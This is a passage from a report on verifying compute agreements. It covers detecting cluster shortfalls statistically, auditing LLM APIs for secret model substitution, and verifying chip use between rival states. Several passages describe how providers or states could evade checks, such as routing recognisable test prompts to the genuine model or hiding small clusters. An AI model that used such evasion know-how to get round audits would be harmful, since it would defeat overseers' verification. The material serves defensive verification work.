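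| Network speed | Time to complete a fixed transfer between chips | Slower transfers because the chips are further apart | A congested switch |
| Useful throughput | Training steps or answers completed per day | Less work from the same number of chips | A change in the customer's own software |

Useful throughput matters most because small losses multiply. Suppose 98% of the promised chips are available, they run without interruption 97% of the time, and they work at 97% of their original speed. Each loss is at most 3%, but the customer gets only 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 92%, of the work it expected.

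Both sides should sign the record. At the end of each week, they can exchange readings, mark any they dispute, and digitally sign the same file. With a weekly deadline, they raise objections while engineers can still inspect the machines.

### Why utilisation is a poor measure of delivery

Many operators report utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that is in use. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), a study of a research cluster at Princeton University, shows that this figure can be badly misleading. The study measured the activity of 319 Nvidia A100 GPUs ten times a second. It was published in October 2026, but its data come from ten days in autumn 2024, when 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs.

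On average, the jobs used 29% of the cluster's GPU computing capacity and 16% of its GPU memory. Half the jobs used less than 5% of their chips' processing units. Yet the median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours to start, and the median multi-GPU job waited two days. Each job reserved whole GPUs, so nobody else could use what it left idle. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.8% of the reserved time.

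The operator had delivered these GPUs, but the users left much of their capacity unused. Low utilisation is therefore not evidence that a controller has supplied too little, nor is a long queue evidence that it has diverted chips. A controller could also cite low average utilisation to justify cutting a team's allocation, even if the team needs every chip for short bursts. In one 16-GPU job that Sheinberg and colleagues examined, the chips were idle for one second in every seven, apparently while waiting for one another.

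Nvidia's standard tool for reading GPU utilisation, nvidia-smi, often overstates it. The tool counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it, so a job that uses one of an A100's 108 processing units can register as 100%. Nvidia's data-centre software offers a better metric, which counts the units in use. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) proposes taking a reading every minute and calling a machine idle if utilisation stays below 5% for half an hour. This would detect an abandoned machine but miss pauses of a second or two.

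Detailed monitoring also uses few resources. The Princeton tool took up about 0.9% of one processor core on each machine and produced 1.5 gigabytes of data a day, so a supplier can hardly object to the overhead. However, the utilisation figures may not apply to commercial AI clusters, because only 343 of the Princeton jobs used more than one GPU, and only seven of those ran on more than one machine.

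### How many days it takes to detect a shortfall

Suppose the reference workload runs once a day and its speed normally varies around a known baseline with a standard deviation of s. The average of n independent readings varies less, with a standard deviation of s/√n. The customer raises an alarm if the average falls more than z_a·s/√n below the baseline, where z_a sets the false-alarm rate. To detect a true shortfall of D with a given probability, called the power of the test, D must exceed that threshold by z_b·s/√n. Solving for n gives:

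n = ((z_a + z_b)·s/D)²

For a 5% false-alarm rate, z_a is 1.645, and for 90% power, z_b is 1.282, so their sum is 2.927. If s is 5% of the baseline and the shortfall is 3%, n is (2.927 × 5/3)², or about 24 days.

| Shortfall | Days needed if s is 5% | Days needed if s is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 215 | 35 |
| 3% | 24 | 4 |
| 5% | 9 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 1 |

Halving the noise cuts the time needed to a quarter, so it is worth making the reference workload as consistent as possible.

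With s at 5%, a test over a 30-day month would catch a 3% shortfall about 95% of the time. It would catch a 1% shortfall only 29% of the time, although a supplier also gains less from such a small cut. In the earlier example of two companies that share a cluster, compliance required a monthly detection probability of 0.11 in ordinary conditions and 0.56 in a lasting shortage. Those thresholds apply only if the injured party recognises a breach, and a slow reading alone doesn't establish that one has occurred.

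Hall's *The Statistical Power Of One-Sample Location Hypothesis Tests* calculates sample sizes for independent readings. Readings from a cluster are often correlated, because a broken switch or a neighbour's large job can slow the cluster for several days in a row. Ten bad days with one cause are weaker evidence than ten with separate causes. If the correlation between readings is 0.5 one day apart and halves with each further day, the number of days needed rises from 24 to about 70. Running the workload more often on the same day helps little if the same problem affects every run.

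An uncertain baseline causes a similar delay. If the baseline is an average of 60 daily readings, the customer needs about 40 days to detect a 3% shortfall. With 30 readings it needs about 115 days, and with only 21 it could not reach 90% power however long it monitored. The parties can avoid this by writing a minimum speed for the reference workload into the agreement, so that the customer compares its readings with a fixed number.

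### Adding up small deviations

The formula applies to a single decision at the end of a fixed period. A customer that checks the average every day and complains the first time it seems low will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time. Continuous monitoring requires a different tool, such as a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

For each reading, the chart takes the amount by which it falls below the baseline, subtracts a small allowance k for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would drop below zero, it resets to zero. The chart signals a change when the total passes a limit h, according to the documentation for JMP, a statistics package.

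A common choice for k is half the shortfall the customer wants to detect, or 1.5 points for a shortfall of 3%. If the baseline is 100 and the first four readings are 96, 99, 94 and 101, the running total is 2.5, 2.0, 6.5 and then 4.0. A lasting 3% shortfall adds 1.5 points a day on average, so the total climbs even though no single reading looks alarming.

The manual for another package, SAS, describes choosing h and k so that the average wait for an alarm is long while the process is on target and short after it shifts. A higher limit lengthens both waits. The table gives approximate averages for independent readings with s at 5% and k at 1.5 points.

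| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Delay for a 3% shortfall | Delay for a 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 30 points | 380 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 40 points | 1,320 days | 25 days | 5 days |

The right limit depends on what follows an alarm. A customer can tolerate three or four false alarms a year if each one only leads to a question to the supplier, but not if each one triggers a penalty. Correlated readings make false alarms more frequent, so the customer should test the chart on data from the acceptance period before relying on the limit.

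### Telling a fault from a deliberate cut

An alarm means delivery has probably fallen, but the cause could be a fault, a legitimate change or a deliberate cut. The customer can narrow down the cause by running the reference workload at the supplier's other sites. If every site slows on the same day, a software update is a likely cause. A slowdown at only one site suggests a cooling or network problem there.

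Comparing results with other customers reveals more. If every customer at a site loses 8%, the supplier may have a fault or may have oversold its capacity. If only one customer loses 8%, either its machines are faulty or the supplier has singled it out. The customer can test which by moving its workload to different chips in the same building, because a limit on its account would still apply there, but a hardware fault would not. The agreement should allow customers to share these readings, perhaps through an auditor, because a confidentiality clause may otherwise forbid it.

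The customer can also compare the date the decline began, roughly estimated as the last day the CUSUM total was zero, with maintenance notices, jumps in rental prices and the start of the supplier's own training runs. A recovery soon after a complaint is suspicious but not conclusive, because an honest supplier also repairs a fault when a customer reports it.

Even when a slowdown fits a suspicious pattern, a fault may still be the more likely explanation. Suppose one slowdown in 20 is deliberate, and a particular pattern, such as one customer losing compute starting the same week as the supplier's own training run, is ten times as likely after a deliberate cut as after a fault. Seeing that pattern raises the odds of a deliberate cut from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%.

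Serious faults can go unnoticed. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A customer might have seen much the same symptoms if Anthropic had secretly switched some requests to a weaker model.

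A customer can't learn from outside measurements who ordered a change, where the missing capacity went or how much capacity the supplier had in total. The supplier's scheduler logs might contain this information, but the customer would have to trust them or find a way to verify them. An agreement can avoid much of this difficulty by defining a breach by what the supplier delivers, whatever its motive, as the earlier model clause does.

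### When the customer sees only a model's answers

Many companies buy access to a model instead of renting chips. They send text to an application programming interface (API), which returns the model's answer. The provider can save compute by sending some requests to a smaller model or by quantising the promised model, which means storing its numbers less precisely.

Resellers have a particularly strong incentive to do this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. It found widespread inconsistencies and, at some endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model), evidence consistent with false claims about the model. But honest providers can also serve the same model differently. *KBF* (2026) points out that an audit has to tolerate differences in software, settings and system prompts (the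 standing instructions that an operator gives a model).

#### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents an early test that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The auditor then lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions at which they match. If answers from the same source match each other more than they match answers from the other source, the two sources probably differ. To check that the gap is not due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a gap that large appears.

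In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected changes such as quantisation with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Some of these differed from Meta's published version as much as an entirely different model would, but a provider can also fail the test by implementing a setting wrongly. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and reports that none of the providers saw the results before publication.

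In a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test usually detected quantised versions of smaller models only about 5% of the time, no better than its 5% false-alarm rate. Differences in honest providers' software could also cause false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor should therefore use prompts that look like ordinary requests, just as a cluster customer disguises its reference workload.

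#### Watching for changes over time

A customer that only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can compare the endpoint's current and past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. They then compare the averages from one day to the next.

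Over more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They had no independent record to check these against, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

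In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues removed that requirement with a method called B3IT. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model keeps giving both tokens, but even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to another.

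#### Catching partial substitution

A provider may replace the claimed model with another for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) presents a test for this case. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own hardware and calculates how unlikely each of the API's answers would be under that model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the likelihood of all the answers together, so the test first corrects for this. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and raises an alarm if there are too many.

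On 26 honest endpoints, the new test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests detected nothing in the main comparisons on short answers. But the new test is much weaker when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, its chance of detecting the substitution was 33% with 200 requests and 62% with 400. In another, it was zero with both 200 and 400.

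The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with longer ones. Running the test requires a copy of the claimed model, so an outsider can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

The accuracy figures below measure different things. For the two methods that detect changes, the score is the chance that the test rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yearly costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

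| Test | What it needs | Reported accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing by Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | 77.4% median power at a 5% false-alarm rate | Under $1 per audit |
| Probability tracking by Chauvin and colleagues | An endpoint that returns probabilities | Score of 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| B3IT by Chauvin and colleagues | Prompts with tied first tokens | Score of 0.9 | $2.20 a year |
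| API-TAIL by Mei and colleagues | A copy of the claimed model | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 per audit, plus 2–8 minutes on a GPU |

#### Measuring speed and length

None of these tests measures speed. A provider that is short of chips can serve the correct model more slowly, refuse more requests or shorten the answers. A customer should send a fixed request at random times and log the delay before the first word, the words per second, the length of the answer and any refusals. The sample-size formula and the CUSUM chart work for these readings too. If speed normally varies by 10% from day to day, a 10% slowdown takes about nine days to detect. The customer should also investigate a sudden speedup, because smaller models usually answer faster and the provider may have switched to one.

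## Verifying compute use between parties that do not trust each other

A customer can time its own jobs to check whether it gets the compute it paid for, but it cannot test a rival's data centre this way. If two AI developers each promise to keep a forbidden project off their chips, or two states each promise to limit their largest training runs, each has to judge what happens inside buildings that the other controls. Both also have secrets to protect, such as their models, training data and plans for new products, so even an honest party may refuse to be checked.

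*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. It starts from the principle that the parties must account for all large-scale compute, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The parties check that each declared use is genuine and follows the rules, and that nobody is using compute without declaring it, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. If every chip-hour has a confirmed explanation, no compute is left for a forbidden project.

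Each party declares its chips, its sites and the work the chips did. The other party then checks that the declaration is complete, that the chips are at the declared sites, and that they did the declared work.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | How many chips a party has received | Usable now, with gaps for older chips | Shows purchases and growth |
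| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, but not their use | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Low |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Usable now, but with uncertain results | Depends on what staff may disclose |
| Location checks by signal delay | How far a chip can be from a known server | Demonstrated, but not yet widely used | Low |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are present | Usable now if the owner allows access | High |
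| Cloud providers' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Low if the provider keeps the details |
| Sensors and network taps | Whether declared work explains the activity | Needs more research | Moderate to high |
| Sampled re-execution | Whether a declared job gives the claimed result | Needs a cluster that both sides trust | Very high without one |

### Declaring chips and sites

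Each party lists its chips by type, serial number, owner and site, and reports every later purchase, transfer and disposal. Inspectors can then check whether the list is accurate. An undeclared chip is also easier to prove than forbidden use, because it violates the agreement even if nobody learns what it was for.

The parties need to decide how small a cluster can be before they leave it off the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a cluster of 2,000 chips would be a serious concern under the lowest ceiling, which it would reach in about two weeks, but almost irrelevant under the highest, which would take it about 40 years.

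Small sites can still matter under a high compute ceiling if they work together. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model, could let clusters of around 5,000 chips each carry out a large run.

A full list would show a rival when a company is about to expand. To limit this, the parties can give their lists to a neutral auditor who passes on only totals and discrepancies.

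### Checking that the declaration is complete

An auditor looking for missing chips needs records that the declaring party did not write. Suppose chipmakers' sales records show that a company received 108,000 chips, but it declares only 100,000. If it can document that it resold 4,000 and scrapped 1,000, the remaining 3,000 are unaccounted for, which is more than enough for a project that needs 2,000.

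This kind of count is feasible because TSMC makes most advanced chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An agreement could therefore track new chips from the factory. Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 500 projects using 2,000 chips each.

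Researchers can sometimes follow chips after the first sale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, mapped routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Such work can expose a smuggling network, but usually only after the network has moved many chips.

Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

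Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, including one that drew 3.2 megawatts. A 2,000-chip project would draw about 2 megawatts. They acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also warn that an owner who conceals a site might hide 10,000 chips or more.

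Small sites are also hard to find from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Like data centres, many factories and cryptocurrency mines use power at a steady rate day and night. For reasons like these, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings.

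People who work on a hidden project may reveal it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, all of which have precedents and need no new technology. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But how well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a 2,000-chip project may need only a small team.

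### Confirming where the chips are

Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin such inspections immediately if they agree to let the inspectors in. The inspectors would also see the site's layout and equipment, which the owner may want to keep secret.

A remote check reveals less, but it can limit how far a chip could be from a server at a known location, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which shows that the reply came from that chip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A reply from a chip 2,500 kilometres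 away would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. The delay method is precise to about 20 miles at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. GPS is less suitable because it is easier to fake and its signals often can't get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

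*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software-only system for verifying chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method's main technical weakness is that anyone who extracted the key from a chip could fake that chip's location, as Scher and Thiergart note, so the chips themselves probably need better protection against tampering.

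The method also reveals little about chips in transit or storage. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

#### US law and Nvidia's tracking software in late 2026

Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.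 Congress still had to pass the defence bill when that report came out.

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On-site audits, location checks based on signal delay, and periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for would each qualify, so a company could comply without any tracking technology. The final wording may differ, although Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little in the final negotiations.

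The June text would also let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It does not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware changes, and it exempts chips inside the United States. A technology industry group objected to the phrase "workload verification methods" in one version of the bill, fearing it could force companies to report what their customers run (DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*). The June text does not contain that phrase.

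In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The article also reports CSET's conclusion that signal-based checks are the cheapest option.

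Nvidia has objected more firmly to remote shutdown. In August 2025 it said its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). Baker and colleagues are also wary of verification tools that can enforce penalties, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any penalty.

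On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The operator installs a program that sends readings from its servers to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says the service can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of older Hopper chips such as the H100. This may be a limit of the product, because researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

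Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, though the count includes chips in the United States, where the requirement does not apply. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for operators that fail to comply. It also has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)).

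Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, because a company can rent one in another country without importing it. Commerce Department rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 require a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that serve customers in countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Enforcing such rules requires information about customers as well as chips.

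### Confirming what the chips did

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and shows that the declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. Suppose a party has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. A forbidden project using 2,000 of them for the whole quarter needs 4.32 million chip-hours. If the other party can confirm 99% of the hours, the remaining 2.16 million are too few for the project. If it can confirm only 95%, 10.8 million hours remain unexplained, which is enough for two such projects.

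Inefficient jobs make the accounting harder. As on the Princeton cluster, a job can reserve a chip for an hour but use only part of its capacity, which leaves room for undeclared work. To rule out such work, the other party has to know how much computation the declared job needed and how efficiently it could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

#### Chip logs, network taps and sensors

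Baker and colleagues propose three technical ways to check a declared job. The most detailed one uses security features inside the chip to record traces of what it did. One such feature, Confidential Computing, protects code and data while the chip processes them. Some versions are already common because they also improve ordinary security. But a state may not trust chips designed by a company in a rival state, and owners might have to replace chips with weak security.

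A network tap is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. Both sides can inspect its design. Because the tap handles sensitive data, the cluster's owner would also want proof that it can't send copies elsewhere. Owners could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

Sensors such as power meters reveal less about the work, but they help estimate a cluster's total activity, which the parties can compare with what they would expect from the declared jobs. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a job if a state were trying to disguise it. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record readings from known jobs for comparison.

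#### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can test whether a developer's declared job is genuine by re-running parts of it. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data used. The verifier picks an interval at random, starts from the state saved at its beginning, repeats the training steps and checks whether the result matches the state saved at its end. Small numerical differences can occur even when the developer is honest, so the parties need to agree on a tolerance.

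Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 20 of them. Re-running 50 random intervals would use 5% of the original compute and have about a 65% chance of catching at least one false interval. Re-running 150 would use 15% and raise the chance to about 96%. These chances hold only if the verifier recognises every false interval it re-runs. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to pass the test.

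Re-execution also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, because the verifier needs the code, data and model. The proposed solution is a small cluster that both sides trust to run the comparison and report only whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

#### Limiting the connections between chips

The parties can avoid inspecting jobs by making forbidden ones impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting 128 chips to one another at high speed but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send a model's answers to users but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. A 2,000-chip project would need 16 such groups, and the slow links would make it hard to use them together.

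This approach needs physical access and monitoring but no access to code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. It would not stop small training jobs within one group. Better methods of distributed training could also reduce how much data the groups need to exchange.

### Using cloud providers as intermediaries

A cloud provider knows which customer rented which chips and for how long, and it can usually see power use and network traffic even if it can't read the customer's data. Information that providers mostly have already could show how much compute a job used and whether the job was training a model at large scale or running a finished one. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argue that providers could secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' activity and enforce rules against violators.

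The provider could tell the other party only how busy the chips are and how much traffic they exchange, so the customer would not have to reveal its code. A job that keeps 2,000 chips busy day and night for three months while they exchange heavy traffic is probably training. A service that answers users' questions tends to have daily peaks in use and lighter traffic between groups of chips. These patterns are only typical, and a customer that knew what the provider was looking for could try to change them.

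A customer could also split its work among several providers. If it rented 500 chips from each of four companies, none of them would know it was using 2,000. To detect this, the providers would have to identify the customer's subsidiaries and share their records with an auditor, who could add up the total.

The bigger problem is that the provider may not be neutral. If SpaceX reported that Anthropic, its tenant and rival, had broken a usage limit, Anthropic would have reason to ask for independent evidence. A provider could also overlook violations by a large customer. Rivals should avoid relying on a provider that one of them owns, unless an outside auditor can inspect the original logs. A company that runs its own data centres has no outside provider, so this method does not cover many of the largest users of compute.

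### How many sites to inspect

Suppose a party has declared 100 sites with 1,000 chips each and is secretly using 2,000 of those chips for a forbidden project. Inspectors choose sites at random, arrive without warning and check every chip. If the project occupies two whole sites and the inspectors visit ten, the chance that they miss both is (90/100) × (89/99), or about 81%, which leaves about a 19% chance of finding the project.

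| Where the 2,000 chips are | Chance of detection with 10 visits | Chance of detection with 30 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at each of 2 sites | 19% | 51% |
| 200 at each of 10 sites | 67% | 98% |
| 100 at each of 20 sites | 90% | Over 99% |
| 20 at each of 100 sites | 100% | 100% |

Random visits are much more likely to catch a project spread across many sites, as long as the inspectors recognise it. At a site with 20 forbidden chips, an inspector who checks 50 chips at random has about a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. Over ten such sites, the chance of missing all the forbidden chips is about one in 30,000. But 20 chips may look like an ordinary experiment, while 1,000 chips on the same job are conspicuous. If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the forbidden chips they check, the chance of detection over the ten sites falls to 63%.

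If inspectors sample chips instead of sites, a violator gains no advantage by concentrating a forbidden project in a few places. If they could remotely check any chip on the list, a random sample of 150 would include one used for the project about 95% of the time, wherever the project was. This is one of the best arguments for developing reliable logs inside chips. Until such logs exist, inspectors can improve their chances by choosing some sites based on unusual power readings or tips from staff, as long as they keep other visits random.

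The number of visits needed depends on the incentive to cheat. The earlier repeated game required a detection probability of 0.11 in ordinary conditions, which ten visits a month would meet even if the project occupied only two sites. In a lasting shortage the game required 0.56, and inspectors would have to make 34 visits a month to reach it.

These probabilities don't apply to undeclared chips, because inspectors can't choose a site that isn't on the list. Spreading hidden chips across more sites has the opposite effect, since each site becomes smaller and harder to find.

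### Where the three reports disagree

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: on-chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and that using several would protect against the failure of any one. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, all six together would have an 88% chance. The three that rely on people, which are the closest to ready, would have a 66% chance.

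The real chance with those three would probably be lower because they can fail together. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would be harder for spies to infiltrate. The technical layers would help guard against this, but Baker and colleagues expect that they could still be evaded until research and testing progress substantially.

Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but they think physical access can often replace missing technology. They consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both unclear. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the proposed solutions for monitored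 sites as unfinished.

Koopmanschap and Barten are nevertheless more confident that governments could control declared sites today. Their confidence depends on inspectors being able to shut a site down, as a last resort, if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Shutting a site down makes sense under a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training, but it is much less useful in a sharing agreement, where the parties need the chips to keep running.

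They are most pessimistic about hidden sites, which they expect to become impossible to find reliably if dangerous projects come to need fewer chips. They also don't address how two rival states would verify each other's domestic enforcement. Baker and colleagues' more cautious assessment is a better guide to that problem. None of the three reports tests a complete verification system, so their estimates of readiness are expert judgements rather than measured results.

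### What carries over to sharing agreements

All three reports were written mainly about limits on AI development, and they assume that a state may put great effort into cheating. Verifying many sharing agreements is simpler. If an agreement covers one named cluster, nobody needs to search for hidden data centres, because chips elsewhere don't affect each party's share.

A complete count does matter when the obligation is a percentage of a company's whole fleet. Under the 5% term in the earlier model clause, a company that has 10 million chip-hours but reports only 8 million would give the institute 400,000 hours instead of 500,000. An auditor could check the total against purchase records, leases and electricity bills, which would be cheaper and more precise than using satellite images.

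Compute accounting carries over almost unchanged. Users of a shared cluster can ask an auditor to add up the chip-hours used by the recorded jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours available. If the operator also uses the cluster, the records should include its jobs too.

Limits on connections between chips could help enforce a lease that lets a customer run trained models but not train new ones. The provider would not have to inspect the customer's code. The limits must fit the customer's workload, however, because a very large model may need more than 128 chips even to answer questions.

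Location checks are less useful to a customer that can visit the building, but they can support a promise to keep work in a particular country. Companies already use signal delays to check where they store data, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The proposed US law applies only to chips sent abroad, so it would not help two American companies that share a cluster in the United States.

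Companies can use weaker technical checks than rival states can, since they can agree on an auditor and sue anyone who gives false information. For a small compute grant, signed logs and an occasional inspection are probably enough. Re-running secret training jobs is worth considering only when the agreement restricts what a party may do with the compute and a violation would cause serious harm.

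## Setting penalties and guarantees, and responding to a suspected breach

Proving that a party broke its promise does little good if the breach was still profitable. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of his 1968 essay) treats an offence as an ordinary economic choice, which people make if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. If the gain is Y, the punishment is f and the chance of conviction is p, the offender receives Y − f with probability p and keeps Y otherwise. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the breach is worth Y − pf, so it becomes unprofitable once f exceeds Y/p.

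### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a landlord can secretly divert some of a customer's chips to a buyer who pays more. The diversion is worth $40 million a month to the landlord, close to the value of a 3% shortfall on Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX. It stops when the customer discovers it after three months, and the customer has a 60% chance of proving it.

The landlord gains 3 × $40 million = $120 million, so the total it pays if the customer proves the breach must exceed $120 million / 0.6 = $200 million. Of that, $120 million may be restitution, which only takes back the gain. The other $80 million makes up for the 40% chance that the landlord keeps the whole gain. With restitution alone, the landlord would still make an average profit of $48 million.

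| Months before discovery | Chance of proof | Landlord's gain | Total payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | $240 million | $800 million |
| 3 | 0.6 | $120 million | $200 million |
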